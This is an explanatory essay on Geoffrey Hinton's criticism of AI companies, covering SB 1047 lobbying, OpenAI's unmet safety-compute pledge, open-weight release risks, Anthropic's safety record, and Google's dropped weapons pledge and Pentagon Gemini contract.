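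The fight over SB 1047 is also evidence against Ng's theory. The bill dealt with catastrophic risks and could have burdened developers of open models, so if Ng were right, the large AI companies should have welcomed it. Instead, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Fortune (2024) listed Ng among the critics on their side. OpenAI's position in May 2023 fits his theory better, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Two years later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

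Anthropic sells closed models, warns of catastrophe and supports regulation. Jensen Huang of Nvidia accused Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, of thinking that only Anthropic should build AI, and Amodei called this an outrageous lie. The $100 million threshold in SB 1047 is evidence against the accusation, because it would have put the bill's duties on Anthropic and spared most of its smaller competitors.

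### A third of the compute

Hinton's demand for a third of computing power had a precedent in July 2023, when OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. Sutskever, Hinton's former student, led the team with Jan Leike.

OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had at the time, but AI companies add compute very fast. If OpenAI's compute grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 percent of the total, even before dividing it over four years. Hinton was asking for a third of whatever compute a company has.

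OpenAI apparently did not deliver even that much. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get compute. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team had never come close to its 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike went to Anthropic, which Fortune (2024) described as the main beneficiary of such departures.

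The labs may have given CBS no figure because safety research has no agreed definition, or because their figures would have looked bad. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer and also easier to sell, and a company that counted all such work could report a flattering share. A demand for a third therefore means little until someone decides what counts. Still, a lab that was proud of its figure could have given it with a definition attached.

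By 2026 Hinton was describing a narrower shortage. In a podcast interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI design*, he said people should want future AI systems to care about humans more than about themselves, and that "almost no resources" were going into how to achieve it. Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". If Benton is right, voluntary pledges will tend to fail as OpenAI's did, and Hinton was right to direct his demand at governments.

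### Weights as fissile material

Hinton based the second demand on cost. He told Silva-Braga that training a very large model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps most criminals out. Someone who already has the weights can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples) for perhaps a few million. He therefore called the weights the equivalent of "fissile material". A few months earlier, in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he had called releasing them "crazy", just after warning that AI would soon make it relatively easy to design something like Covid.

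The comparison understates how hard a release is to contain, since governments can guard or recover uranium but nobody can recall a file once people have copied it. It also overstates how much the weights help an attacker. A bomb-maker with enough fissile material has overcome the hardest obstacle, while a would-be poisoner with a set of weights still needs a laboratory, materials and skill. The argument is stronger for withholding the most powerful models than for withholding all of them, because the danger a release adds depends on the model's capability.

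Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that many startups build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) quoted to Wiener his own statement that open sourcing had long been "a critical driver of innovation and security". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose institute receives some funding from Google, warned in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* that Wiener's proposal could concentrate AI in a few big companies.

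Li's point is hard for Hinton to dismiss, because he distrusts those companies too. If nobody releases weights, the people he called "oligarchs" in July 2025 keep the best models to themselves. He can answer that a few owners are easier to regulate than millions of anonymous users, but that depends on governments regulating them. Amodei has tried to sidestep the dispute by calling open source a "red herring". Fortune (2025) reported his reason, which is that large language models are opaque even to people who can inspect them. This is a reason to doubt that open weights bring the scientific benefits of open code, but it doesn't address their value to a startup that only wants to run the model.

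OpenAI went ahead in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, it tried the attack Hinton feared by fine-tuning the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that the result stayed below its own threshold for high risk. OpenAI was right to run this experiment, but it was judging its own product, and the weights will still be in circulation when others find better ways to retrain them.

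### Hinton and Anthropic

Hinton was less critical of Anthropic than of other AI companies. In April 2025 he called it "the most concerned with safety" and noted that many safety researchers had moved there from OpenAI, but he feared that its investors might push it to release products too soon.

In the 2026 podcast interview he described the company as "caught in a bind" between staying safe and raising the money it needed to compete, according to the clip description in Lifeboat Foundation's *Geoffrey Hinton*. He also said that listed companies are "legally required" to try to maximise profits but not "to not wipe out" human beings, as CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on corporate responsibility* quotes him. The law is looser than that, because American directors have wide discretion over how to serve their shareholders. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must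 weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. This allows Anthropic to put safety first but does not require it to, and investors can put considerable pressure on the company without suing.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that the company was shedding a "veneer of safety", though in her view its policies had always neglected the everyday harms of existing chatbots. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, a spokesperson told City AM that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (*Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*). PBS reported that the company had also said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

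In November 2026, as investors bought Anthropic's newly listed shares, Hinton told Kennedy it was good that the company was at least warning of the dangers, and he still described it as worrying more about safety than its competitors. But he doubted its reason for pressing on, which was that China might otherwise get there first. He asked whether one should work for such a company in the hope that it wins the race, or "just try and slow everything down anyway". Kennedy placed him firmly among those who want to slow down.

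## Google's dropped weapons pledge and Hinton's criticism of it

Hinton criticized the whole industry for its lobbying. He also singled out Google, where he had worked for ten years, for deleting its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. How serious a breach that was depends on what Google had promised.

### The 2018 pledge

Employee protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google had developed AI to analyse drone footage, led Google to make the pledge. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google ended its involvement in Maven, and Pichai published the company's AI Principles on June 7.

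Most of the principles were goals, such as avoiding unfair bias. The pledge was a short list of applications that Google would not pursue. It ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury ...". It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and technology whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The remaining item, technology likely to cause overall harm, was less absolute. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

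Google's pledge ruled out weapons, however good the case for building them, but the company never gave up military work in general. Pichai wrote that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Bergen noted in Bloomberg that week that this left Google's cloud business free to pursue government deals. Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract later that year, but in December 2022 the Pentagon made it one of four suppliers on a contract worth up to $9 billion.

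It isn't clear that the pledge would have excluded Maven. Software that picks out objects in drone footage has many uses, and Google could have argued that injuring people was not the software's main purpose. But the news agency AFP, in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), described Maven as research into helping weapons systems identify targets.

### What changed in February 2025

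On February 4, 2025, Google removed the whole list and replaced the old principles with three broad aims: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. The company now commits in its *AI Principles* to "appropriate human oversight" and to aligning its work with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It kept a softer version of the human rights commitment but dropped weapons and surveillance as categories.

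Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in Google's post *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it "within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should together create AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They did not mention weapons. When AFP asked about the deleted promises, a Google spokesperson referred the agency to the post.

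Their argument supports working with democratic governments, including their armed forces, which Google was already doing. To justify dropping the weapons clause, they also needed to show that democracies need Google's help with weapons in particular, which they did not try to do. They announced no rule limiting such work to democracies.

Hassabis was later asked whether he had compromised, since DeepMind had sold itself to Google in 2014 on the condition that its technology would not be used for military purposes. He answered that the world had become much more dangerous, but that "nothing's changed about our principles", which had always been about weighing benefits against harm. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher who resigned from the company that year, quotes this answer and objects that the point of a principle is to bind you beforehand,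 so that a tempting case can't change your mind. Google did weigh benefits against harm in general in 2018, as Hassabis said, but it excluded weapons whatever the benefits. It now applies the weighing test to everything, including weapons, which is a large change.

Andrew Ng, who had accused big AI companies of spreading fear to win regulation, welcomed the decision. He told a conference for military veterans that he was "very glad" Google had changed its stance, and asked how an American company could refuse to help the country's own service members. The list of permitted work shows that Google had never refused all such help, so the question is whether that help should include weapons. Amnesty International called the decision shameful and warned that AI could drive surveillance and killing on a vast scale. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American non-profit, also objected.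 Ng's concern for the soldiers who would use the technology is compatible with Amnesty's concern for the people it would be used against.

### "Very disappointed"

In its written story, CBS News reported only that Hinton appeared particularly disappointed with Google. In the full interview, which CBS recorded that April at the Toronto offices of the investment firm Radical Ventures, Silva-Braga asked Hinton whether he was disappointed that Google had gone back on its promise. Hinton said he was "very disappointed," particularly since he knew that Google co-founder Sergey Brin did not like military uses of AI. Asked why Google had done it, he said he had no inside information but speculated that the company was "worried about being ill-treated by the current administration" if it would not make weapons for the United States. Turner reproduces the exchange in his essay.

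A month later Hinton was harsher, telling Radio New Zealand that the change showed the company's principles were "up for sale", according to RNZ's *The good, the bad, and the apocalypse* (2025). This was a different accusation, because giving in to a threat is not quite the same as selling out for money. Hinton offered no evidence for either motive. Google changed its principles a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. That timing fits both of Hinton's explanations, but it also fits the one Hassabis and Manyika gave.

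Hinton's tone was very different from May 2023, when he left Google and largely praised its conduct. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, responded to him then by citing the company's AI principles, and Hinton was now objecting to the removal of part of them. His criticism is consistent with his earlier praise, which was for Google's conduct before the change. He had also long disliked military AI, and had left the United States in the 1980s partly because he disapproved of military funding for the field.

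CBS News printed no reply from Google about weapons. The only question it described asking the companies was about compute, so Google may not have had the chance to answer Hinton's criticism there. The closest thing to an answer is the post Hassabis and Manyika published more than two months before Hinton spoke.

### Gemini at the Pentagon

In December 2025, the Pentagon began offering Gemini, Google's main AI model, on its unclassified systems. The deployment covered 3 million Pentagon personnel, according to a daily.dev summary of an article from The Next Web. The Pentagon also wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, including on classified networks.

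Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic went to court, and Turner quotes a judge who called the label "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". This is the best support for Hinton's speculation about Google, because the administration punished a company for withholding its AI from certain military uses. But it did so a year after Google changed its principles, so the episode makes the fear look realistic but doesn't show that Google acted on it.

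Google still turned down some military work. Bloomberg reported that on February 11, 2026, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, though Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing".

In April, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified AI contracts. News broke at the end of the month that Google had signed one.

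The Pentagon has confirmed how broad the arrangement is. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, named Google among eight companies whose new agreements, in his words, supported the armed forces "for all lawful use cases". The more detailed terms come from press reports that Turner quotes. According to those reports:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
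- Google must help to adjust the AI's safety settings and filters when the government asks.
- Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

If the reports are accurate, the limits are weak. Turner reads "should not" as a non-binding expectation. Even a binding version would allow autonomous weapons with "appropriate" oversight, and a company without a veto could do little if the government interpreted that word loosely. However, OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) slightly overstates the problem by describing the contract as having no restrictions on these uses. The contract apparently has some, but no clear means of enforcing them.

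Google's management defended the approach to staff, saying that giving "API access to our commercial models" on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can check those requests for misuse. Turner doubts that Google could check requests for classified work. He guesses that the military runs Gemini on isolated machines that send nothing back to Google. This is plausible, since it would be strange for an army to send secret plans through a supplier's ordinary servers.

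Dropping the 2018 pledge removed an obstacle to the contract, though it did not make the contract inevitable. Google could hardly have kept to the old weapons clause while agreeing to every lawful use of Gemini. The clause covered a technology's "implementation" as well as its purpose. Even if Google had argued that Gemini is a general-purpose tool rather than a weapon, an army that built it into a system for choosing targets would arguably be implementing it to help injure people.

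### Turner's resignation

Turner had tried to get better terms. He organised a petition to Dean that about 250 colleagues signed, and wrote a 25-page proposal for what Google should offer the Pentagon. Under his plan, the military could not use Google's AI to select and attack targets without human control over each engagement, or to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. It could still use the AI for missile defence and logistics. He sent the plan to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Turner says he never received their assessment. He resigned after Google signed.

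In his essay, Turner says he thinks fear of the Trump administration partly explains why so many prominent people in AI kept quiet about the Pentagon's demands, and he cites Hinton's speculation about Google as support. He also quotes Hinton's remark from June 2026 that only "public pressure" will rein in the big AI companies, and asks, "So where was the pressure?" The question is partly for Hinton, who had signed an international call for "red lines" on AI in September 2025 and spoke by video link at a Paris conference in February 2026, where Turner was seeking public statements in support of Anthropic. Turner hoped that other scientists there would involve Hinton, but does not report that anyone asked him.

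Turner is a participant with a grievance, and he warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations. But his case against the company rests mainly on Google's published principles and the reported contract. His proposal is a good answer to Hassabis and Manyika because it would let Google help a democracy's armed forces while refusing particular uses. The Pentagon would probably have rejected it, given how it treated Anthropic. Turner accepts this and says that Google could then have walked away.

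Dean and Hassabis had both signed a separate pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argued that staying at Google after the deal was hard to reconcile with that pledge. On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and Dean announced that he was leaving the company. Turner added a note to his essay welcoming Dean's decision but acknowledging that no public information linked it to the Pentagon. The dispute had hurt morale. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that insiders listed a fight over defence contracts, along with delayed models and high-profile exits, among the reasons staff wondered whether Google had lost its way.

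### Ukraine and Hinton's second thoughts

By then Hinton had become less sure about military AI. In an interview NBC News published on June 9, 2026, he called the matter "more complicated than I used to think". He had once believed that people should try very hard to prevent lethal autonomous weapons. But he said that "Ukraine is surviving because of drones" and that, if modern warfare depends on them, it is "very hard to argue that one country should refuse to do it". Business Insider's *‘Godfather of AI’ Says War in Ukraine Changed His View* (2026) adds that he remained uneasy and called the situation "a mess".

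Google made a real change when it dropped its weapons pledge. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported that Hinton had argued earlier that robot soldiers would make it easier for rich and powerful countries to invade small ones, because no dead soldiers would come home to cause a political backlash. Drones have helped Ukraine, the smaller country in its war, to resist, but they also help the invader. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reported that both sides use AI-powered drones, which bears out some of what Hinton feared in 2023 about Putin and such weapons.

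The example does not fully support the conclusion Hinton drew from it, though. Business Insider pointed out that humans largely pilot and direct Ukraine's drones, so the country's survival so far is better evidence for the value of cheap drones in large numbers than for that of weapons that choose their own targets. *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI's role in warfare after Ukraine conflict* (Çıtak, 2026) credits this qualification to Hinton, but in Business Insider's earlier account it is the reporter's own. Human control may soon give way to AI. According to Kakissis, President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

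Anyone who thinks companies should never help with military AI now has to explain what Ukraine should have done without it, and Hinton no longer claims to have an easy answer. That makes Google's decision to work on national security easier to defend, but it doesn't settle whether Google should have kept its promise. Hinton was talking about what a country under attack can reasonably refuse, whereas a government is still free to find another supplier if one company declines to build weapons. The Pentagon contract also reportedly covers any lawful purpose, not just defence against invasion.

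Google never promised to leave its principles unchanged. In 2018 Pichai wrote of a "willingness to adapt our approach", and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four years later might justify such a change. But he had also called the principles "concrete standards", and employees who stayed after Maven had reason to rely on them. Google could have narrowed the weapons clause, for instance by allowing weapons that keep a human in control of each attack, and explained why. Instead it deleted the promises on both weapons and surveillance, and the use of drones in Ukraine does not explain why it dropped the one on surveillance.
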